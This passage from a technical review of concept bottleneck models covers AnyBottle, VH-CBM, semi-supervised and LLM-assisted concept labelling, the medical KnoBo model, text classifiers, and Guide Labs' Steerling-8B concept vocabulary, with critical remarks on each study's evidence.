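AnyBottle, presented by Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, adjusts both the vocabulary and the number of concepts used for each image. It starts from 8,192 unnamed features found by a sparse autoencoder and a black-box classifier, the teacher, trained on the same image encoder. It then adds concepts one at a time:

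1. Fit the concepts chosen so far to the teacher's outputs, and calculate what they leave unexplained.
2. Take the images with the largest unexplained part, and find the regions that the teacher relies on but the current model doesn't.
3. Among the concepts active in those regions, add the one that best matches the unexplained part.

On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the eleventh round added a concept for toothed chains, which made the model better at recognising chainsaws. The process stops when the model is about as accurate as the teacher or no longer improves. The table compares this selection with picking at random from the same 8,192 features. The gap is the difference between the model's accuracy and the teacher's, in percentage points, with each class counted equally.

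| Dataset | Concepts, AnyBottle | Gap | Concepts, random choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| 15 types of machine | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

A few hundred features chosen at random were about as accurate as the selected ones, except on skin lesions. Careful selection provides a shorter list of concepts that are easier to interpret. Stammer and colleagues measured the similarity in meaning between the image regions that most activate each concept, and the selected features scored higher than the random ones on all six datasets.

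The final classifier learns to work with any number of concepts, taken in the order AnyBottle added them, so it can stop early on an easy image. It needed two concepts to identify a gorilla with 90% confidence, but 14 to identify a polar bear with 95% confidence. The method also works on text. For sorting news articles by topic, AnyBottle kept 94 concepts and matched the 90.4% accuracy of a linear probe on 31,477 features.

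AnyBottle chooses concepts because they reproduce the teacher's behaviour, so if the teacher relies on a misleading cue, the short list will include it. An automated agent names the concepts by testing which images activate them, for example by editing a picture to see whether a concept responds to colour or shape. This is practical for a few dozen features but would not be for thousands. Stammer and colleagues didn't require a person to check the names in their experiments, but they recommend doing so before anyone uses such a model for consequential decisions.

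## Adding a small number of expert labels

Developers can also combine the two sources of labels. In their comparison of labellers, Debole and colleagues suggested that developers get manual labels for the concepts that a VLM handles badly. Researchers have since tested several such mixtures with different amounts of human labelling, and the results give some idea of how much each further label helps.

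### How VH-CBM spreads a few labels

A VLM's verdict on a single image may be wrong, but its embeddings still tend to place similar images close together. A person's label for one image is therefore evidence about its neighbours. *Concepts Worth Having* uses this idea in a model called VH-CBM (vision-plus-human-guided CBM), which works in four steps:

1. A frozen encoder turns every image into an embedding.
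2. People label the concepts in a small number of images.
3. For each concept, a Gaussian process estimates from these labels how strongly the concept is present in any other image, and how uncertain that estimate is.
4. A linear layer learns to predict the task from the estimates, using the class labels of the whole training set.

The concept's name plays no part in the calculation. As in Post-hoc CBM, a concept means whatever the labelled examples have in common.

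A Gaussian process estimates an unknown quantity at new points from its known values elsewhere, on the assumption that nearby points have similar values. VH-CBM measures the similarity of two embeddings a and b with

- K(a, b) = α² · exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ρ²)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between them, ρ controls how far a label's influence reaches, and α controls how much the values vary. Training adjusts both, starting from ρ = 1.41 and α = 1. Suppose one image is labelled, with a value of 1, and the expected value without any labels is 0. With the starting settings and no noise in the label, the estimate for an image at distance 1 is 0.78, with a variance of 0.40. At distance 2 it is 0.37, with a variance of 0.87. Very far from the labelled image, the estimate returns to 0 and the variance to 1, as if there were no labels.

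Some concepts, such as the possible colours of an object, exclude each other. For these, VH-CBM fits one process to each concept and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1, so evidence for red lowers the probability of blue.

### Results with 340 labelled images

The researchers began with 40 randomly chosen images and all their concept labels. They then added five batches, each with as many labels as 60 fully labelled images, which brought the total to the equivalent of 340 images. They repeated this with three random seeds and two encoders, CLIP and DINOv3. DINOv3 is a purely visual encoder, so that version of VH-CBM doesn't use a VLM. All labels came from the existing datasets, so no specialist took part.

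The table shows concept F1, which for each concept is the average of the F1 scores for detecting its presence and its absence. A model that always predicted "absent" for a concept found in 14% of images would score 0.46.

| Dataset | Share of images labelled | Best VLM-CBM, no human labels | Ordinary CBM, 340 images | VH-CBM, CLIP | VH-CBM, DINOv3 | Ordinary CBM, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
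| Shapes3d | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

VH-CBM recognised concepts better than the VLM-CBMs on every dataset. On CUB, the DINOv3 version also beat the ordinary CBM trained on all the labels by this measure, but the fully labelled model had the higher concept AUC (0.97 against 0.94). The two models use different encoders. On CelebA, the fully labelled model was clearly better by both measures. It also kept the concepts more separate, with a disentanglement score of 0.75, compared with 0.43 for the better version of VH-CBM.

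CUB's class-level labels also make its result less impressive than it looks. About 164 of the 200 species would appear among 340 randomly chosen training images. If an encoder places birds of the same species together, a Gaussian process can copy a neighbour's labels. Shapes3d is a better test because its labels describe individual scenes. VH-CBM's results on it were fairly close to those from full labelling, with less than 1% of the labels.

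### Labels or encoder?

The ordinary CBMs use a ResNet-18, so the table mixes the effect of the labels with that of newer encoders. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the concepts from the same embeddings with the same number of labels. VH-CBM beat the probes in six of the eight combinations of dataset and encoder. With DINOv3, the probes matched or slightly beat it on CelebA and skin lesions, perhaps because a linear classifier is enough to predict these concepts.

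Even this comparison gave VH-CBM an advantage, because it could choose which concepts to have labelled, while the probes received labels for randomly chosen images. When VH-CBM also used random images, it led in at least six combinations with few labels but in only four with all 340 images. A simple linear classifier on a modern encoder can therefore provide much of the benefit.

Labels do help when the encoder stays the same. On CUB, the first 40 labelled images raised concept F1 about 32% above that of CLIP's own text-based scores. Further labels added much less. A probe trained on all 4,800 images scored only about three percentage points higher than VH-CBM, with 14 times as many labels. Replacing CLIP with DINOv3 added seven points without any new labels and raised task F1 from 0.80 to 0.88, compared with 0.69 for the fully labelled ResNet-18 model.

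### Whether the model's confidence is right

*Concepts Worth Having* measures calibration with the empirical cumulative calibration error. It sorts the n predictions for a concept from the lowest score to the highest and keeps a running total of the difference between the outcome R (1 if present, 0 if absent) and the score S:

- C_k = (1/n) Σ (Rⱼ − Sⱼ), summed over the first k predictions

The error is the gap between the highest and lowest values of this total. For scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with outcomes 0, 0, 1 and 1, the total starts at 0, falls to −0.15 and returns to 0, so the error is 0.15.

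VH-CBM's average error was between 0.02 and 0.04 on all four datasets, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the fully labelled CBM. The CBM's training gave extra weight to the rarer outcome in unbalanced data, which may have distorted its probabilities. Linear probes on CLIP embeddings had errors of 0.02 on Shapes3d and 0.07 on skin lesions, but 0.28 on CelebA and 0.23 on CUB. The probes had as many labels as VH-CBM, so VH-CBM's advantage on CelebA and CUB probably comes from the Gaussian process.

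### Correcting CLIP's scores

Other methods keep CLIP's text-based scores and use human labels to correct them. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that CLIP tends to apply a bird's main colour to its whole body. For one orange and black bird, CLIP's highest-scoring phrases included an orange throat, forehead and wing. After correction, they included a black wing and a black nape.

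The model adds the output of a trainable linear layer to CLIP's scores. The training objective rewards predicting the right class and matching the human labels where they exist. A contrastive term in the objective also pulls together the concept scores of images from the same class and pushes apart those of images from different classes, which spreads the effect of the labels to unlabelled images.

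| Dataset | Concept labels used | Concept accuracy, before → after | Task accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 30% | 24.4% → 63.5% | 75.8% → 81.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 49.0% → 81.1% | 90.1% → 93.2% |
| RIVAL, photographs with 18 concepts | 0.1% | 58.9% → 77.5% | 95.6% → 98.5% |

The CLIP encoder doesn't change, so it can't explain the gains by itself. But the new layer also learns from the class labels and receives image features that CLIP's scores don't use, so the higher task accuracy may not come from the human concept labels. The concept accuracies can't be compared with those of other studies, since always predicting "absent" would normally score far above 24% on CUB. The contrastive term assumes that members of a class look alike, which would be a problem for species in which males and females have different plumage.

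The human attributes barely distinguish California gulls from western gulls, or common terns from Arctic terns, so Selvaraj and colleagues also added 32 of LaBo's machine-written phrases for each of these four species. Accuracy on CUB rose from 81.5% to 82.6%. They had identified the four species from errors on the test images, so the result may overstate the benefit.

### Copying labels from similar images

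*Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives each unlabelled image a weighted average of the concept labels of its nearest labelled neighbours. The model also compares each concept's embedding with every region of the image and marks the concept as present if the average similarity is high enough. Training pushes these two sets of provisional labels to agree. The table shows concept accuracy as the number of human labels increases.

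| Dataset | One image per class | 5% of images | 10% | 20% | All images, best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 89.0% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 92.1% | 96.4% |
| AwA2 | 85.1% | 95.4% | 96.5% | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| White blood cells | 91.5% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 94.4% | 95.3% |
| Skin lesions (Derm7pt) | 66.6% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 76.5% | 77.2% |

These results suggest that the first labels help most, but AwA2 and the usual version of CUB are unsuitable for measuring this. Both datasets assign concept labels by class, and Hu and colleagues assume that the class of every training image is known, so a lookup table built from one labelled image per class would recover all the other concept labels without error. The blood cell and skin lesion datasets are more informative. On skin lesions, going from one labelled image per class to 20% of the images raised concept accuracy by about ten points and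 task accuracy from 66.8% to 74.6%.

Hu and colleagues conclude that both sets of provisional labels are necessary, but their tests only partly support this. On CUB with 10% of the images labelled, removing the neighbours' labels left concept accuracy at 91.0%, while removing the region-based labels reduced it to 80.6%. With 20% of the images labelled, their model was more accurate at the task than Label-free CBM on three of the four datasets, for example 74.6% against 55.4% on skin lesions, but less accurate on CUB (70.1% against 74.3%). Label-free CBM used concepts written by GPT-3, so these differences don't come from the labels alone.

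### Combining many cheap labels with a few good ones

Human labels can also correct a model trained on a much larger set of noisy labels. Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021) did this for fraud detection in online payments in *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability*. They used a shop's existing rules to label millions of transactions for 14 concepts. For example, a rule that a customer had tried several cards in a week implied the concepts "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". People labelled about 1,300 more transactions. They either trained the model on the noisy labels first and then adjusted its last layers with the human labels, or mixed both kinds in each training batch.

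These mixtures improved concept prediction by 9% and fraud detection by 418% compared with training on human labels alone. The second figure is a poor measure of the effect of concept labels, because the comparison model was trained on only 842 transactions and so also lacked millions of reliable fraud labels that the other models had.

In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Bo and colleagues (2023) combine human and ChatGPT labels for restaurant and film reviews. They train the model on blends of two reviews. If a blend is 70% a review that praises the acting (labelled 1) and 30% a review that does not (labelled 0), its label for "good acting" is 0.7. This makes the model less sensitive to any single wrong label.

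### A guarantee without human labels

In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (February 2026), Li and Huai proposed a way to make automatic labels more reliable without asking people. The method starts from object detections like those of VLG-CBM. It keeps a detection only if the detector's confidence is at least 1 − λ, and uses a set of calibration images to choose λ.

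Three losses, each between 0 and 1, measure the quality of the concepts kept for an image. They are high if the concepts fit the image no better than those of other classes, if they leave out much of the class's list, or if they repeat one another. For a loss with a permitted average of α and N calibration images, the method finds the smallest λ for which

- average loss on the calibration images ≤ α − (1 − α)/N

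With α = 0.2 and N = 1,000, the limit is 0.1992. The small margin below 0.2 guarantees that the expected loss on a new image is at most 0.2, if that image comes from the same source as the calibration images. The method then uses the largest of the three values of λ.

None of these losses compares a label with a person's judgement. CLIP measures how well the concepts fit the image, and the other two losses depend only on the meanings of the phrases, so the guarantee doesn't limit how often the model labels a white belly as yellow. The published formula for the first loss is also hard to reconcile with the results. With ten classes and concept lists of similar length, keeping a class's whole list would give a loss of about 0.89, but Li and Huai report 0.68 on CIFAR-10.

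Accuracy on CUB was 75.5%, compared with 74.4% for VLG-CBM. For the worst-predicted species, it was 25%, compared with 20%. The gain for the worst-predicted species came from another part of the method, which pastes image patches showing rare concepts into other training images; without this step, accuracy was also 20%.

### Which labels to ask a person for

VH-CBM selects the labels about which its Gaussian processes are most uncertain. In each round, it draws 95 images at random. On CelebA, which has 39 concepts, this gives 3,705 possible labels, and people supply the 2,340 most uncertain, the number needed to label 60 images completely. The paper reports that this makes labelling more efficient, but its final results give little support for this. With CLIP, choosing labels this way improved concept F1 by 0.01 to 0.03 over labelling random images. With DINOv3, it lowered F1 by 0.02 to 0.04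 on three datasets and made no difference on CUB.

Uncertainty alone may be a poor basis for choosing which concepts to label. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing labels for a model that scores chatbot answers on concepts such as helpfulness and honesty. Choosing the concepts with the most uncertain scores was not significantly better than choosing at random. Expected information gain, which estimates how much a label would reduce the model's uncertainty about its predictions, improved concept accuracy fastest but did not improve predictions of which answer people would prefer. GPT-4o supplied the labels in this experiment in place of human annotators.

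Disagreement between models can also signal which labels a person should check. *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (2025) accepts an image label when several VLMs agree and asks a person only when they don't. This saves work but misses any mistake that all the VLMs make.

A model can also ask for help when it is already in use. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, score each possible question by

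- α · uncertainty about the concept + β · its influence on the answer − γ · its cost

Suppose all three weights are 1. A concept with an uncertainty of 0.9, an influence of 0.3 and a cost of 1.0 scores 0.2. A second concept, with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, scores 0.8, so the expert labels that one first. For chest x-rays, Chauhan and colleagues consulted specialists and set costs of 1, 3 and 10 for easy, moderate and difficult findings. Across three datasets, with five questions per image, this method improved results by 5–10% compared with other ways of choosing questions.

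Real users may benefit less than simulated ones. For one photograph of a bird, the model requested labels for the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were folded. The simulation could supply these from CUB's class-level labels, but a person looking at the photograph could not. If nobody is available to provide labels, a model can instead avoid concepts it predicts with low confidence. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to reduce the share of correct diagnoses based on at least one wrong concept from 27.1% to 9.6%.

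### How much work this saves

Full labelling requires a label for every concept in every training image. The table compares this with VH-CBM's 340 images. A VLM-CBM needs no human concept labels for training.

| Dataset | Full labelling | 340 images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 48,000 × 42 = 2,016,000 | 14,280 | 210,000 |
| CelebA | 25,000 × 39 = 975,000 | 13,260 | 195,000 |
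| CUB | 4,800 × 112 = 537,600 | 38,080 | 134,400 |
| Skin lesions | 7,000 × 7 = 49,000 | 2,380 | 7,000 |

Kumar and colleagues paid at most four cents per label in 2009. At that price, full labelling of CUB would cost about $21,500 and partial labelling about $1,520. Specialists would charge far more than crowd workers. De Santis and colleagues paid 16 cents per concept for GPT-4.1, and at that price about 1,000 machine labels for each of the 112 concepts would cost $18.

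The last column shows the concept labels needed for validation images, which the figure of 340 images leaves out. The researchers chose the models' settings by measuring concept F1 on these images. If they used the whole validation set, the CUB experiment required about 172,000 human labels instead of 38,000. A developer with a small budget would have to use fewer validation images or keep the default settings.

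Counting labels can also overstate the annotator's work. An annotator can supply all seven labels for a skin image by choosing one of seven lesion types, and can describe a bird in CUB with 28 choices instead of 112. Requesting only the most uncertain labels loses some of this advantage, because the annotator must look at up to 95 images per round instead of 60.

Describing each of CUB's 200 species once takes 200 × 112 = 22,400 class-level labels, fewer than VH-CBM used, and gives every training image the same labels as the full dataset. Partial labelling saves work only when the concepts vary within a class, as they do in CelebA and in individual photographs of birds.

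## Medical images and language models

Concepts in medical images vary within a class, because two patients with the same disease can show different signs. Specialists have to label these signs, which keeps the datasets small. SkinCon contains 3,230 photographs of skin disease that dermatologists labelled for 48 concepts, or about 155,000 labels. Derm7pt has only seven concepts, taken from a checklist that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. Almost any reader can judge whether a restaurant review praises the food, but there is no agreed list of concepts for text in general. Medical researchers therefore use language models mainly to replace scarce labellers, while researchers working on text also need them to come up with the concepts.

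A bottleneck can reduce accuracy on medical data, although it did not on knee x-rays. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou compared models on skin diseases and tumours in *Overcoming Interpretability and Accuracy Trade-off in Medical Imaging*. An ordinary CBM reached 79.9% accuracy on the skin images and 49.0% on the tumours, against 83.4% and 51.1% for a network without concepts. Adding a second output that predicted the diagnosis directly during training raised the CBM's accuracy to 84.0% and 53.4%, although the final diagnosis still came from the concepts. Some concepts in the tumour data, such as age and gender, come from patients' records rather than visible signs.

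### Concept labels from radiology reports

Hospitals already hold many specialists' observations in the written reports that accompany x-rays. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, used these reports to train KnoBo, a CBM for medical images. Several of them had also developed LaBo. Their method has four steps:

1. Search 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, for the names of the diagnoses. GPT-4 reads the passages found and writes concepts as questions, such as "Is there lung collapse?"
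2. Search again using the new concepts, and repeat until there are 150.
3. For x-rays that have a report, ask a second language model, Flan-T5-XXL, whether the report implies each concept. Train a simple classifier for each concept to predict these answers from the image.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict the diagnosis from the 150 concept probabilities.

The x-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, which contains 377,110 images. Checking every report for every concept would take about 57 million judgements, far more than specialists could make. A language model can label the concepts from the reports, but its labels can be wrong wherever a report is incomplete. A radiologist looking for pneumonia may not mention an old rib fracture, and the model would then have no basis for marking the fracture as present.

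No comparable reports existed for skin lesions, so GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, wrote captions for 56,590 pictures. Unlike the x-ray labels, the skin labels are therefore not based on a specialist's reading of the image.

KnoBo also restricts how the final classifier uses the concepts. For each diagnosis y and concept c, a language model states whether the concept should count for the diagnosis (P = +1) or against it (P = −1). With N diagnoses and k concepts, training adds the penalty

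- (1/(N·k)) Σ |tanh(W_yc) − P_yc|

The function tanh maps each weight W to a value between −1 and 1. If a concept should count in favour of a diagnosis, a weight of 1 adds 0.24 to the sum and a weight of −1 adds 1.76. The penalty discourages the classifier from treating lung collapse as evidence of health because of a coincidence in the training data.

### When the hospital or the patients change

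Yang and colleagues built ten tests around such coincidences. In one, all the training x-rays with a positive diagnosis came from one source and all the negative ones from another, and the test images reversed this pairing. An end-to-end network scored 99.9% on images paired as in training and 0.1% on the reversed ones, as expected of a model that recognises the source instead of the disease. Other tests used sex, age, race or skin colour, the patient's position during the x-ray, or the part of the body instead of the source. The researchers also tested the models on ten datasets without an artificial pairing.

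| Model | X-rays, same pairing | X-rays, reversed | X-rays, ordinary data | Skin, same pairing | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Linear probe | 95.2% | 30.7% | 73.8% | 91.9% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
| LaBo | 93.5% | 34.8% | 72.1% | 89.9% | 51.4% | 80.0% |
| Network trained on the concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% | 88.9% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
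| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

KnoBo was much more robust than the end-to-end network, but it still relied on the misleading cue in some tests. On x-rays with the cue reversed, it scored about 79% when the cue was sex or race, 52.3% when it was the source, 45.3% for the patient's position and 38.8% for age. The last two scores are below the 50% expected from guessing. On the skin test that reversed two hospitals, in Barcelona and Vienna, KnoBo scored 77.5% and the end-to-end network 10.0%. A complete reversal is much harsher than the change a model would normally face on moving to a new hospital.

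The network in the fourth row of the table learned from the same data as KnoBo's concept classifiers but had no bottleneck. It gained 38 percentage points on reversed x-rays, compared with KnoBo's 42, and about half of KnoBo's 23-point gain on reversed skin images. Much of KnoBo's improvement on reversed x-rays therefore seems to come from the concept data rather than the bottleneck, although KnoBo kept more of its accuracy on ordinary images.

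A bottleneck with a poorly chosen vocabulary gave little protection against misleading cues. LaBo selected its phrases using the training images of each test, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this let the misleading cue affect the choice. KnoBo used one vocabulary for all x-rays and another for all skin images. Replacing its concept classifiers with scores from a CLIP model adapted to medical images lowered a combined measure of accuracy on all the tests from 73.7% to 69.9% on x-rays and from 78.2% to 73.4% on skin images.

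On ordinary x-rays, KnoBo was only 0.7 points less accurate than the linear probe. On ordinary skin images, it was 6.2 points less accurate than the end-to-end network. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to the lack of large-scale data for learning the concepts. The lack of specialists' reports may also have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the captions' quality from the effect of their number.

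### Relevant questions and correct answers

Two medical students rated 30 concepts from each vocabulary on scales from 1 to 4. The PubMed concepts for x-rays scored 3.70 for relevance to diagnosis but only 2.77 for whether an image could show them. The skin concepts scored 3.83 and 3.20. GPT-4's concepts scored slightly higher for relevance when it wrote them without documents, at 3.83 for x-rays and 3.93 for skin. Retrieving articles increased the combined accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it more clearly helps by giving each concept a source that a doctor can check.

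The students judged whether the questions were sensible, but didn't check the language model's answers for particular images. Checking the answers matters because the general-purpose VLMs in *Concepts Worth Having* recognised types of skin lesion little better than chance. KnoBo's classifiers learned from medical data, so they may do better than those VLMs, but KnoBo's diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure how much better.

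Reports also cannot replace specialists where few reports exist, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their method hard to apply to rare conditions. They recommend using such models together with medical experts, who do not fail in the ways the models did in the tests.

### A concept layer in a text classifier

A text classifier usually turns a text into an embedding and predicts a class from it. A concept bottleneck model adds a concept layer between these steps. Tan and colleagues found that Koh and colleagues' method of shrinking an existing layer did not suit language models, whose embeddings contain far more numbers than there are concepts. They instead kept the embedding and added a linear concept layer after it. A concept such as "food" in a restaurant review can be positive, negative or unknown, and the classifier predicts the reviewer's rating from these values.

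Labelling text is slow because an annotator may have to read a whole text to label one concept. Tan and colleagues therefore used a small number of human labels to guide ChatGPT. For film reviews, people supplied four concepts: acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography. Given these as examples, ChatGPT generated more, such as "soundtrack". The prompt for labelling a review included three human-labelled examples, one for each possible value.

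In Tan and colleagues' tests with human labels, models trained jointly predicted both the concepts and the ratings better than models whose two stages were trained separately. They think this is because joint training keeps adjusting the large language model's encoder to the task. Models without a bottleneck usually still had the best task scores.

Asking a language model about every concept in every text is expensive for large datasets. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes an earlier text classifier that depended on GPT-4 both to define the concepts and to label them. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculate that labelling DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, would take about 267 million queries (560,000 texts × 476 concepts). They used ChatGPT only to list concepts for each class. A smaller model then scored each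 concept by how similar its embedding was to the text's, which took about 1.6 hours for the largest datasets.

These scores were often wrong, so the researchers corrected them using the class labels. For a text of class y and a concept c with score S, the new score is

- S if S is positive and ChatGPT listed c for class y
- 0 otherwise

They then trained the concept layer with the same cubed similarity as Label-free CBM, and then a sparse linear classifier. The table shows accuracy on film reviews (SST2), Yelp reviews, news articles (AG News) and DBpedia. For the second column, Llama 3, an open language model, labelled only 1,000 texts in each dataset.

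| Dataset | Labels from Llama 3 | Similarity scores | Scores corrected by class | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 92.7% | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp | 95.3% | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News | 89.7% | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia | 98.4% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Sun and colleagues write that their model significantly outperforms the Llama-based one even without the correction, but the table shows this on only one dataset, by less than half a percentage point. The advantage is larger after the correction, which does not check whether the text expresses the concept. Suppose a review praises the lobster but gives the restaurant a bad rating because of the price. If ChatGPT listed "amazing flavors" only for positive reviews, the correction sets that concept to zero. The label then reflects the rating rather than what the review says about the food, much as CUB's class-level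 labels describe the species and not what is visible in a particular photograph.

Crowd workers found the units' names appropriate. They read the texts that activated a unit most strongly and rated how well its name fitted them, from 1 to 5. The corrected model averaged 4.12, against 2.75 for the model trained on Llama's labels. This test uses the clearest examples of each concept, so the ratings are weak evidence of how well the names fit mixed reviews.

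Users can also remove a concept they consider unfair. Sun and colleagues deleted "overpriced" from the Yelp model because its meaning varies between people and places. This changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about the price. In one of them, the prediction was then based mainly on the concepts "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes". The model had evidently learned, to some extent, to detect praise in negative reviews, even though the labels were designed to exclude it.

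### Images and text in one bottleneck

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) used both images and text to classify news articles as sport, music, food or technology. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the concepts, of which 195 remained after annotation. CLIP scored them against each article's picture, and a sentence-embedding model scored them against its summary. The paper used the sum of the two scores as the true concept value.

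Their model, f-CBM, has two features meant to reduce leakage. One is a penalty on any difference between the information that a predicted concept ĉ and its reference value c carry about the class Y:

- ((I(ĉ; Y) − I(c; Y)) / H(Y))²

H(Y) is the entropy of the class, which is 2 bits for four equally common classes. If the reference value is 0.3 bits and the prediction is 0.9, the penalty is (0.6/2)² = 0.09. The other feature is a more flexible predictor, which gives each concept a learned curve for each class instead of a single weight. For example, increasing the score for "athletic performance" favours sport only up to a certain level. The concepts' contributions are still summed, so a reader can plot each curve to see that concept's effect.

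The next table shows results with the smaller of the two CLIP encoders they tested. Leakage is given as a share of H(Y).

| Dataset | Accuracy, no bottleneck | Accuracy, Label-free CBM | Accuracy, f-CBM | Leakage, Label-free CBM | Leakage, f-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (text only) | 90.6% | 91.0% | 90.6% | 0.212 | 0.005 |
| News with pictures | 98.5% | 98.1% | 97.7% | 0.388 | 0.005 |
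| CUB, 15 species | 91.3% | 69.8% | 79.3% | 0.063 | 0.026 |

The penalty clearly reduced leakage and barely lowered accuracy on news. Early in training, the concept "athletic performance" had different typical scores for articles about food, music and technology, although it should not distinguish them. Later these differences almost disappeared. On the birds, the bottleneck still lowered accuracy by 12 points, even though the researchers had generated the accompanying text from the birds' attributes.

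If CLIP systematically gives "athletic performance" higher scores for technology than for food, that information is part of the reference value, so it doesn't count as leakage. The intervention test on news, in which f-CBM was the only model that improved consistently, has the same limitation, because the corrections that Moreau and colleagues call "expert" used values from CLIP and the sentence model. A journalist's corrections might have a different effect.

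### Concept layers in text generators

A short list of concepts does not contain enough information to select each word from a vocabulary of thousands, so Sun and colleagues added a layer of unnamed units beside the concept layer in their text generator. The model could then have bypassed the concept layer by encoding the concepts in the unnamed units. To prevent this, they trained a separate classifier to predict the concepts from the unnamed units, and trained the units to make those predictions fail.

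Their concepts were the datasets' own class labels, such as the four topics in AG News, which made concept accuracy easy to check. They tested whether strongly activating a unit produced text of that class. It did in 85% of cases for AG News and 76% for DBpedia, compared with 52% and 21% without the opposing classifier. They also trained a chatbot with four units, one each for harmless requests, harmful requests, harmless answers and toxic answers. It identified harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, but these concepts are little more than categories in the training data.

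In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released a model with a far larger vocabulary, described in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026). Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters and learned from 1.35 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. It generates text by filling in masked tokens, several at a time. The company's technical report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains that the model splits its internal state h for each token into three parts:

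- h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of learned directions for 33,732 named concepts. The second, û, is the same kind of sum for about 101,000 unnamed concepts, and the residual, ε, is the remainder. The model's last layer is linear, so the score of each possible next token is also a sum of contributions from these parts.

### How Guide Labs labelled 33,732 concepts

No existing vocabulary covered the web pages, scientific articles and computer code in the training data, so Guide Labs built one from the documents themselves:

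1. Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. Mistral Small, an open language model, gave each passage about 10 to 15 free-form tags, which produced 14 million different tags.
2. Group the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning. Remove about 17,000 that Mistral rated as incoherent, have it name the rest and merge near-duplicates.
3. Train a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts to new text, and use it to label all 11 billion passages.

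The final vocabulary also includes 126 labels from fixed lists, for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment.

A label applies to a whole passage, but the model has to detect concepts in individual tokens. If pₜ is the predicted probability of a concept at token t, the probability that it appears somewhere in the passage is

- 1 − Π (1 − pₜ)

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. Training compares this number with the passage's label. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a missing label as "unknown", not as evidence that the concept is absent. But the published loss treats a missing label as a zero, which penalises the model for detecting a concept the labeller missed.

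### Checking the names and the labels

Mistral also rated how relevant the labels were to their passages, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). Its original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them 3.50. Labels from the smaller model, which supplied Steerling's training labels, averaged only 2.94 on new passages. Guide Labs counted any rating of at least 2 as a success, although 2 can mean a "surface-level mention". Mistral could have been lenient because the labels were based on its own tags and names, but people who rated a sample of 50 passages gave scores about 0.4 higher. The ratings cover only the labels assigned, so they don't measure how many concepts the labeller missed.

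A separate study tested whether the concepts' names made sense to people. For each concept, Guide Labs listed the words with the highest lift, a measure of how much more common a word w is in passages labelled with concept c than in all passages:

- lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "orbit" is one word in 10,000 overall but one in 200 in passages about astronomy, it is 50 times as common in those passages, so its lift is 50. Nine people saw the words for 100 concepts without the concepts' names and wrote their own names for them. They judged that 55% of their responses described a recognisable concept, 27% were borderline and 17% were incoherent.

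Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and those written by people 3.50, while the names of similar but different concepts averaged between 2.1 and 2.7. Mistral had an advantage because it was given each cluster's tags, while the people were given only the list of words. The result supports the naming method, but it covers about one in a thousand concepts and doesn't show whether individual passages have the right labels.

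### Named concepts and the model's output

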